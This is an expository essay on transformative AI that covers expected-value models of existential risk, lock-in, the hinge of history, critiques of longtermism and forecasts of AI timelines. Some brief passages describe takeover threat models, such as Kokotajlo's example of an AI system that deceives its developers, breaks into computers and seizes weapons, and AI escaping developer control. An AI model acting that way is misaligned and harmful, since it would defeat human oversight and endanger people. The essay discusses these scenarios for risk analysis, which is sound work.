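Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, and these add up to v/r. So:

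gain = f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove now, but it also means that humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving a risk of 20 percent is therefore worth the same as halving a risk of 2 percent. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain one century's worth of human life, which is a great deal but not an astronomical amount.

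The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk is r this century and then falls to a lower level, s, for good. Survival is now worth v plus v(1 − s)/s, which adds up to v/s, and the gain becomes:

gain = f × r × v/s

Suppose r is 10 percent and a programme cuts this century's risk by 1 percent of its size, to 9.9 percent. If the risk in every later century stays at 10 percent, the programme is worth 0.01v. If the risk falls to 0.1 percent after this century, the programme is worth 1v, a hundred times as much. The programme reduces this century's risk by the same amount in both cases, so the extra value comes entirely from the lower risk in later centuries.

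Thorstad calls the belief in such a fall the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The fall must be steep, and it must come soon because humanity has to survive every dangerous century before it reaches the safe ones. His general formula gives the following gains for the same programme.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
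|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.10v | 0.045v | 0.011v |
| 0.1 percent | 1.0v | 0.39v | 0.016v |
| 0.01 percent | 10v | 3.9v | 0.067v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time left.

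Several other changes to the model raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. Later centuries might be better than this one, with more people living better lives. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 percent is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Growth matters enormously only when the risk is already low. At a risk of 0.02 percent per century, a 10 percent cut is worth about five million centuries under the faster growth. Reducing the risk in every century also adds little if the risk is high and value does not grow. Cutting a constant 20 percent risk by a tenth for ever adds only five-ninths of the value of one century.

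These results weaken the ordinary case for safety work less than they first appear to. The programme in the previous section cut an overall risk of 0.5 percent by one part in ten thousand and saved 4,000 expected lives. If the risk stayed at 0.5 percent in every later century, and each century were worth eight billion lives, the simple model would put the gain at 800,000. Counting the future would therefore multiply the benefit by 200, even without a time of perils. But the argument that the benefit is large enough to outweigh everything else no longer holds, and it weakens most for people who think the risk is very high.

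The extinction route also requires AI to be capable of causing extinction. In 2018, Garfinkel had doubts about the published arguments for this. In the scenario they usually described, one system made a sudden jump in ability, then its designers gave it a simple goal that it pursued to disaster. He pointed out that machine learning developers instead tend to shape a system's behaviour while its abilities grow. Developers could also train systems to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces, so human preferences might not be uniquely hard to teach. He offered these points as reasons to consider the arguments unsettled, not as a refutation.

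### Reasons to expect lasting safety

The long-run case therefore depends on humanity becoming much safer once the dangerous period is over. It is not obvious why that would happen, because people who think the risk is high generally blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord describes humanity as a young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither of them gives much detail about why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk so steeply. He takes unity as an example. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population merged with everyone else, the number of people whose safety its government cares about would grow 20-fold. For India or China, which each have more than 15 percent, it would grow less than sevenfold. That should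 make governments take the risk more seriously, but it would not reduce the risk nearly as much as the argument requires.

A more developed argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who built an economic model of the problem in 2020. As people become richer, each extra bit of consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. A rich society should therefore move workers and research from making consumer goods to improving safety. The model gives the risk at time t as

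δₜ = δ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and the other symbols on the right are constants. Under a range of conditions, a society that allocates its resources in the best way drives the risk towards zero, after a dangerous period that may last centuries.

Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but he has two main doubts. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, which fits climate change better than AI or engineered diseases, where the danger grows with technology itself. Safety research can also create new risks. A system for deflecting asteroids would have mining and military uses, and Ord and others think it could send more asteroids towards the Earth than away from it. Second, the model assumes that society allocates resources well. Each country gets only part of the benefit of reducing a global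 risk and would prefer others to pay, and people worried about existential risk usually complain that the world spends far too little on reducing it.

Settling other planets might also help, since one disaster would no longer reach everyone. This works well against natural disasters, but Ord puts the existential risk from those at only one in ten thousand over the next century. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would have more warning, but we probably won't have them for thousands of years, and a dangerous period that lasted until then would not be short.

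Bostrom suggested that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. This is the most important argument here, but Thorstad deliberately leaves it out, saying only that the question is too complicated to settle in the same paper. That leaves a large gap for anyone applying his result to transformative AI. Believers in the long-run case also need to defend Bostrom's claim in particular, because the other reasons are weak.

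Even if humanity faces the danger from AI only once, other risks would limit the long-term value of safety work. Almost two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six risk estimate comes from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend. If that part of the risk vanished after one success and the rest recurred every century, the remaining risk would be about 6 percent per century. The gain from safety work this century would then be a little under three times what it is when the risk never falls. For a gain of a hundred times or more, AI would also have to suppress engineered diseases, wars and unforeseen dangers for thousands of years. That would require some institution or set of values to become extraordinarily stable.

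### Lock-in

History offers little support for that kind of stability. Garfinkel found few decisions whose effects had lasted even for centuries, and fewer still where people could have predicted whether the result would be good. The major religions are the clearest exceptions. He also mentioned the Constitution of the United States, drafted in 1787, only seven years after the date of his imaginary Englishman. So some people of that generation did make a choice that still shapes the world, but it concerned government rather than steam engines, and they could not have known what it would mean for a country of more than 300 million people.

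Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would remove many causes of change. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors want different things. An institution run by AI systems would not need to replace its members. It could store an exact digital record of its original goals, use error correction to keep the record intact, and restore any system that had drifted from it. If it also had enough military and economic power to defeat every rival, nothing on Earth might be able to dislodge it. They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

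This claim is only about what would be technically possible, not whether anyone will build such an institution or whether the major powers would let it gain control. It also depends on engineers being able to make an AI system reliably follow a chosen set of goals, a problem that safety researchers have yet to solve. If they never solve it, the outcome could still be permanent, but it would reflect values that nobody chose.

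Karnofsky relied on a similar idea in his 2021 "Most Important Century" series, where he argued that this century could determine what life is like for billions of years. His main example was "digital people", computer simulations of human minds. They would not have to age or die, and whoever controlled their virtual world could program parts of it never to change. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called this idea one of the two weakest parts of the series and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". No detailed technical report supported it at the time. *AGI and Lock-In* later provided much of the missing detail on whether lock-in is feasible, but much less on how likely it is.

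Lock-in could make safety last, but an authority stable enough to keep the risk of extinction very low for a million years would also be stable enough to keep a bad regime in power for that long. Garfinkel pointed out that it is hard to know what to lock in when everything else about the world will change. MacAskill urges caution for a related reason: educated Europeans in 1600 generally accepted slavery, torture and the lower moral standing of women, and he thinks people today may be making equally serious moral mistakes. If so, the most useful work would be to prevent anyone from locking in their values early, a goal people can pursue without knowing what the ideal future looks like.

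### Early choices at high speed

The effects of AI might also last because people have to make many important decisions in a very short time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. They do not think this depends on AI systems improving their own software. In their summary of the paper, they say to expect this pace once AI meaningfully replaces human researchers, even if the computing power available for AI stops growing. The "grand challenges" they foresee include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that depend on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

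In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill illustrated this by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. Only three months would then separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last a little over a day. Human thought and institutions would not speed up to match. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, said that with much less time the American side would probably have taken riskier and more aggressive decisions.

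MacAskill agrees that many of these problems, but not all, are best left to future AI systems, which should be much better at solving them. A government that has seized permanent power will not step aside because a later AI system recommends it, and advice about how to share out the resources of space will come too late if somebody has already taken them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026, he called the character of AI systems, which developers are choosing now, the most underrated lever for a good future.

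The argument about speed gives good reason to expect mistakes, but hasty decisions are not necessarily permanent, and governments often reverse bad policies. The claim that these decisions would be hard to reverse needs a separate argument, usually one about lock-in. The pace of change is also uncertain. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, observes that technologies with many uses have usually transformed societies very gradually, though he thinks AI that replaced human labour in most domains could bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A slower transition would leave more time to notice and correct errors.

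Garfinkel also warned in 2018 that if a community's interest in AI stays the same while its reasons keep changing, that may be a sign of motivated reasoning. The reasons have since shifted from accidents with a single superintelligent system towards a longer list of political and social problems. But new reasons can also be a sensible response to new evidence, and there is now far more evidence about AI than in 2018.

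He did not conclude that people should stop working on AI. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of long-term impact, and he thought AI safety and governance stood "head and shoulders above most areas" because they at least had plausible ways of achieving it. 80,000 Hours (2020) described him two years later as still supporting the growth of the field while believing that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny. His objection is therefore best understood as a test for particular projects. Research that makes an extinction-level accident less likely passes fairly easily if such an accident is possible, while a plan to improve the politics of the distant future is much less likely to pass.

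### Is the present an unusually influential time?

Even if some generation will face a decision with permanent effects, it may not be this one. In that case, a longtermist could do more good by saving money for later. MacAskill calculates that a sum growing at 5 percent a year after inflation would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years. Spending the money now makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

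MacAskill tests the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. He defines how influential a time is by how much expected good a given amount of resources can do if spent directly at that time rather than invested. He borrows the phrase "the hinge of history" from Parfit, who used it to describe the present.

MacAskill's main argument against the claim starts from how unlikely it is before considering any evidence. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people, the chance is still one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times likelier to appear if the claim is true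 than if it is false. Under reasonable assumptions, a randomised trial result that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance is only about three times likelier if the hypothesis is true. The evidence about AI consisted of informal arguments, and MacAskill thought it more likely that those arguments contained a mistake than that the claim was true.

People have often believed that their own time was decisive. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a minister in ancient China, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

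Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the tiny starting probability comes from how MacAskill words the claim. MacAskill assumes that humanity will have a vast future. Parfit meant almost the opposite, that humanity's survival is now in doubt. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent, because humanity would be certain to survive for a very long time.

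The chance of being among the million most influential people is much higher if the future might be short. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, that chance is the average value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average value of N. Mogensen supposes a 10 percent chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, which is at least thirteen orders of magnitude more than MacAskill's figure. This is still small, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of more than 8,000.

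MacAskill had partly anticipated this. In a note he added to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 post where he first set out the argument, he explained that he was testing the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. He thinks anyone who believes in a time of perils or in lock-in must give that combination a significant probability, provided humanity acts wisely. Mogensen's correction still matters, because someone deciding whether to prevent extinction cannot take survival for granted.

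Ord proposed a different starting probability that makes earlier people more likely to be the most influential. MacAskill answered that the result depends heavily on which group of people one counts, and that Ord's method would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past. He prefers to leave humanity's young age out of the starting probability and weigh it afterwards as evidence.

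MacAskill also argues that influence has been rising. Someone in 1600 had little idea of the dangers humanity faced and held moral beliefs that most people now reject, so they would have done better to pass their money on to the present. As knowledge continues to grow, people in the future should be able to do more good than people today. Mogensen objects that this argument mainly compares the present with the past and offers little evidence about whether influence rose steadily across earlier periods. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent creating more altruists as investment, but apparently counts other efforts to change people's values as direct spending. For a longtermist, almost anything worth doing is done for the distant future and could be seen as investment.

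MacAskill accepted that some evidence supports the view that we live at the hinge of history. The strongest evidence is that economic growth cannot continue at anything like its present rate for long. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. A civilisation that is inventing things quickly is also more likely to come across a decisive invention. He took this as a reason to think that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, but not necessarily now.

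By 2025 he had largely changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing forecasts that expect broad historical trends to continue with forecasts based on the details of how a particular development works. The second kind, he said, had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and progress in AI. He added that investment in AI was going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once and makes the next five to ten years special. He acknowledged that most superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, did not share his views.

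This is good evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, and progress since then has strengthened it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the effects will last. Correctly predicting the growth of solar power shows forecasting skill over a decade or so, but nobody has a track record of predicting which decisions will still matter in a million years.

MacAskill argued in 2019 that a longtermist does not need to win this debate. Given the stakes, he thought even a 0.1 percent chance of living at the hinge might make work on extinction or lock-in better than work with short-term benefits. That may be right under expected value reasoning, but it raises the problem of reckless bets from the previous section again. Thorstad's result also limits the argument, because the stakes are that large only if survival leads to a long period of safety.

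### Objections to the values themselves

Some critics reject the values that give the far future so much weight. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, set out the best-known criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of several of these movements look forward to technology that would let people overcome their biological limits or spread through space.

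Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that they have inherited some of its discriminatory ideas about which people and abilities are valuable. They also argue that these movements helped start the race to build AGI, and that the promise of a future utopia lets powerful people dismiss the harm they are doing to marginalised groups today. Their engineering objection is that a system that is supposed to do everything has no defined purpose to test it against, so developers cannot establish that it is safe. They would prefer systems built for specific, well-defined tasks.

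The argument about future people can be sound even if some of its supporters have had bad motives, so the history does not refute it. The history is more relevant to lock-in. If a small group might shape institutions that last for millions of years, it matters a great deal whose idea of a good life they follow, and Gebru and Torres give reasons to distrust the people most eager to do it. The criticism also applies unevenly, since many people who work on AI safety belong to none of the seven movements, and some who do belong want to slow the race to AGI.

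One can also reply that the case for safety work does not need longtermism. Thorstad allows that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and says that his results do little to challenge them. The calculation in the previous section was of this kind. This reply does not address Gebru and Torres's engineering objection to AGI, which does not depend on concern for the far future. But that objection is also about safety, and someone who accepts it has a reason to worry about the companies now trying to build AGI.

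## When is it expected, and how would anyone know it had arrived?

How urgent these worries are depends on when transformative AI will arrive. Researchers call estimates of this date "timelines". As Karnofsky argued, if it arrives soon, there is little time to build a research field, but work on today's systems is more likely to still be relevant.

### Why Karnofsky said "at least 10 percent"

Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, and wrote that the only defensible position on the date was "one of very high uncertainty". He looked first at surveys of experts. The one he found most useful, from 2014, asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10 percent chance of AI that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical worker. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034.

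He gave this little weight because he thought most of the researchers had answered off the cuff. Enthusiasts might give dates that were too early, while others might give dates that were too late because they projected past progress forward without allowing for all the people and money now entering the field. He also looked at forecasts of when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Such computers might already exist, but that was little help in predicting when anyone would know how to program them.

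Karnofsky's main argument was about how many new ideas AI still needed. Transformative AI was probably far off if reading a paper, choosing a research question and designing an experiment each required a completely different algorithm, but it might be close if one general method could learn all three. He thought either was possible, but recent progress in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, made the second look more plausible. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate in an image recognition contest fell from 28.2 percent to 3.6 percent, while a trained human got 5.1 percent wrong. The same approach had greatly improved speech recognition and helped a computer beat one of the world's best Go players. He thought one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality might be enough.

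To test this, six researchers, including his three advisers, listed the kinds of reasoning that people could do but AI could not. None of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error, and several might have the same solution. The researchers' combined views suggested a probability of at least 10 percent.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that AI researchers had always been too optimistic. He found one period of overconfidence, before the mid-1970s, but thought researchers had been fairly cautious since then. Progress in the ten years after he wrote supported his main argument, because the same general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and translate languages.

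### Cotra's calculation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to replace some of this judgement with a calculation. This required a more exact definition of transformative AI. As she explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), she defined it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25, growing about 32 percent a year instead of about 3 percent.

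Her report, which Open Philanthropy lists as *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*, works roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using the methods of 2020. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, which is where the title comes from.
2. Project how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount.
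3. Project how quickly computation will get cheaper.
4. Project how much a leading company or government will be willing to spend on training one model.
5. Find the first year in which somebody could afford it.

If S is the spending in dollars, P is the computation each dollar buys, A is the efficiency of algorithms compared with 2020, and R is the computation required with 2020 methods, training becomes affordable when

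S × P × A ≥ R

R is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so the method gives the probability that somebody could afford R by each year, rather than a single date. Cotra's median was 2050.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates. Suppose that better algorithms alone had to make training a thousand times more efficient. This would take about 26 years at 30 percent a year, but just over six at 200 percent. Cotra forecast roughly the lower rate, and the actual rate was roughly the higher one, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that looks back at the forecast. She was close on spending and on the price of computation. She had said in the report that algorithms were the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

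In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, which Stein-Perlman (2022) reported to effective altruists in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her figure for 2036 was more than three times Karnofsky's minimum. Her estimate changed partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast and she had become more optimistic that developers could train a transformative model on short tasks, and partly because she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative. However, she thought regulation and the huge investment required might cause delays.

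### How long a task can AI complete?

Forecasters now have much better data on what AI systems can do. The most widely used comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

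METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days counting only from 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025.

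Even people who follow this work closely have had trouble predicting its pace. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure is close to what she predicted, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

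Extending this trend to a working year, about 2,000 hours, takes a little over six doublings from 27 hours. AI would reach that horizon in the autumn of 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in the middle of 2030 at seven months. The harder problem is knowing which horizon, if any, would amount to transformative AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, consider this a huge weakness of such forecasts even for a narrower milestone, AI that could replace a company's programmers. They doubt that any finite horizon would be enough to show that AI had reached that milestone.

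The measurements also have technical problems. By January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had estimated the times for the rest. The 12-hour figure that surprised Cotra had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

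Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes progress in the years when models were moving through the easier range a poor guide to later progress, though the best models passed that range some time ago.

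A more serious doubt is whether progress on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. METR's November tests included some tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

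Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Most jobs consist of real projects, which are messier than test tasks. So METR's work is strong evidence that AI is improving very quickly at well-defined technical tasks, but much weaker evidence about when it could do most jobs.

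### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Roughly, this means that an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the group member who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

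Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

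They then used several methods to predict what would happen next, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same estimate from METR. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

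The group's earlier scenario was also somewhat too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster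 said 2047.

These dates are earlier than they would be without the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give AGI about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and would put even odds at some later date.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | AI fits at least one part of his longer definition, such as the test about jobs and wages | At least 10 percent by 2036 |
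| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar than in her 2020 report | 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 60 percent by 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
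| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 25 percent by 2039 and 50 percent by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from these different milestones. AI could take over research at AI companies while still performing badly in another profession, which would satisfy the first of the AI Futures Project's tests but fail the panel's. But surpassing top experts at virtually everything is at least as demanding as the panel's test of ability, so the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will progress.

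The panel also answered a question closer to Karnofsky's idea. The question used a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance by 2039. Perhaps they think AI could transform the world without mastering every desk job, the possibility that made Karnofsky want a separate term. They may also have answered two differently worded questions inconsistently.

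The panel's dates may be too late, judging by its record on near-term progress. Its median forecasts for METR's 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasters more widely had underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

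Todd also found that most forecasters, including himself, had been right not to expect large effects on economic output or employment by now. So forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI's capabilities but not about its economic effects, and a forecast of transformative AI depends on both.

### Has it already arrived?

Karnofsky intended his longer definition to help people judge whether transformative AI had arrived. Two of its three parts can help only in retrospect, because historians might take decades to agree on what mainly drove such a large change. An AI system that fits either part could already exist without anyone being able to confirm it.

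The test about jobs and wages is easier to apply, because it depends only on what AI can do and at what price. AI in late 2026 almost certainly fails the part about most full-time jobs. A large share of the world's workers in 2016 were growing food, building, driving, cleaning, or making and moving goods, and AI cannot do most of that work unaided.

The part about half of all wages is harder to judge. Office and professional work in rich countries accounts for a much larger share of the world's wages than of its jobs, so AI might pass this part with little physical ability. It can already do many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But a job also requires reliability and judgement, and if a model succeeds only half the time, someone still has to find its mistakes. Judging by METR's results and the companies' own data, AI probably does not pass yet. A more certain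 answer would require testing it on a sample of the work people did in 2016, weighted by pay.

Figures on AI use cannot show whether transformative AI has arrived. Todd reports that workers used AI in 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. This figure includes tasks where AI only helped, which do not count under Karnofsky's test, and leaves out tasks that AI could have done but was not asked to do.

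Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy also thought AI's impact might be determined well before anyone felt it. So a fairly normal economy in 2036 would not by itself prove the forecast wrong.

### Could it be too late before the economy speeds up?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, thinks it is a mistake to wait for economic signs. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he objected to a growing habit of using world output to say when transformative AI would arrive and how suddenly. Cotra's definition was one example. Another was the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Output would grow by about 19 percent a year for four years, which would be a very clear warning.

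Kokotajlo argued that what matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent a bad outcome. He thought this could easily come before economic growth accelerates. An AI system that could deceive its developers, break into other computers and gain control of weapons would not have to speed up growth first. The same could be true of a small group that used AI to seize power.

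Rules and customs could also keep the effects of powerful AI from showing up in economic statistics. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that governments might prevent AI from transforming industries such as housing and medicine. Very capable systems could then exist without making most people richer.

Cotra's definition avoids part of this problem. In the version Kokotajlo quotes, it assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so slow adoption does not affect the arrival date. But the definition does not help if software that can take control arrives before software that can speed up growth tenfold.

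One reply is that the most dangerous systems will probably not appear without warning. Companies sell AI as soon as it is useful, and a system able to outwit governments would probably follow weaker systems that were already worth a great deal. Economic figures cover the whole economy, anyone can check them, and developers cannot improve them by training a model to pass a test. They are especially useful for detecting harms such as widespread job loss, which would show up in statistics on employment and wages.

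So far, events support Kokotajlo's claim that economic output is a late signal. AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while its effect on total output remains small. This does not show that a point of no return will come before faster growth, because nobody has observed such a point.

The revenue of AI companies may be a useful compromise, since it responds much sooner. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December. Their revenue is still only about a thousandth of world output, too little to stand out in the growth figures. Lifland and colleagues now use revenue to help estimate when AI will be able to automate programming.

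### Thresholds of capability and of impact

The people responsible for safety need to know that a system is dangerous before it does any damage, so a threshold based on what AI can do is more useful to them than one based on what it has done. A company can test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack before releasing it, while historians can only judge whether the model's effects compare to the steam engine's after those effects have occurred.

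Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no good scale for measuring AI capability, because an extra point on a benchmark does not always represent the same amount of improvement. This is a serious problem for extrapolating trends, but less serious for capability thresholds, which only require a yes or no answer to a specific question. People must still be able to answer that question, however. The AI Futures Project's milestone of a superhuman AI researcher depends on whether a company would prefer AI without human researchers to human researchers without AI, a choice it will probably never face.

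Crossing a threshold of this kind would not prove that the world was about to change, either. Tom Davidson, who wrote several of Open Philanthropy's reports on AI forecasting, says in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's assessment of Anthropic strongly supports the view that AI will soon automate AI research. He finds it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still slow them down.

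Researchers also disagree about whether automated AI research would transform the economy or have less dramatic effects. Because of this disagreement, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

For safety, the best thresholds are tied to a particular danger, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, escape its developer's control or do AI research without human help. A model that crossed one of these thresholds would justify precautions even if the economy never grew any faster. But laboratory tests cannot confirm that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution, because that is a claim about its effects.

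## What has the idea changed in funding, companies and research?

Funders spend far more on AI safety than they did when Karnofsky made his case in 2016. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people and helping new organisations to start), and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

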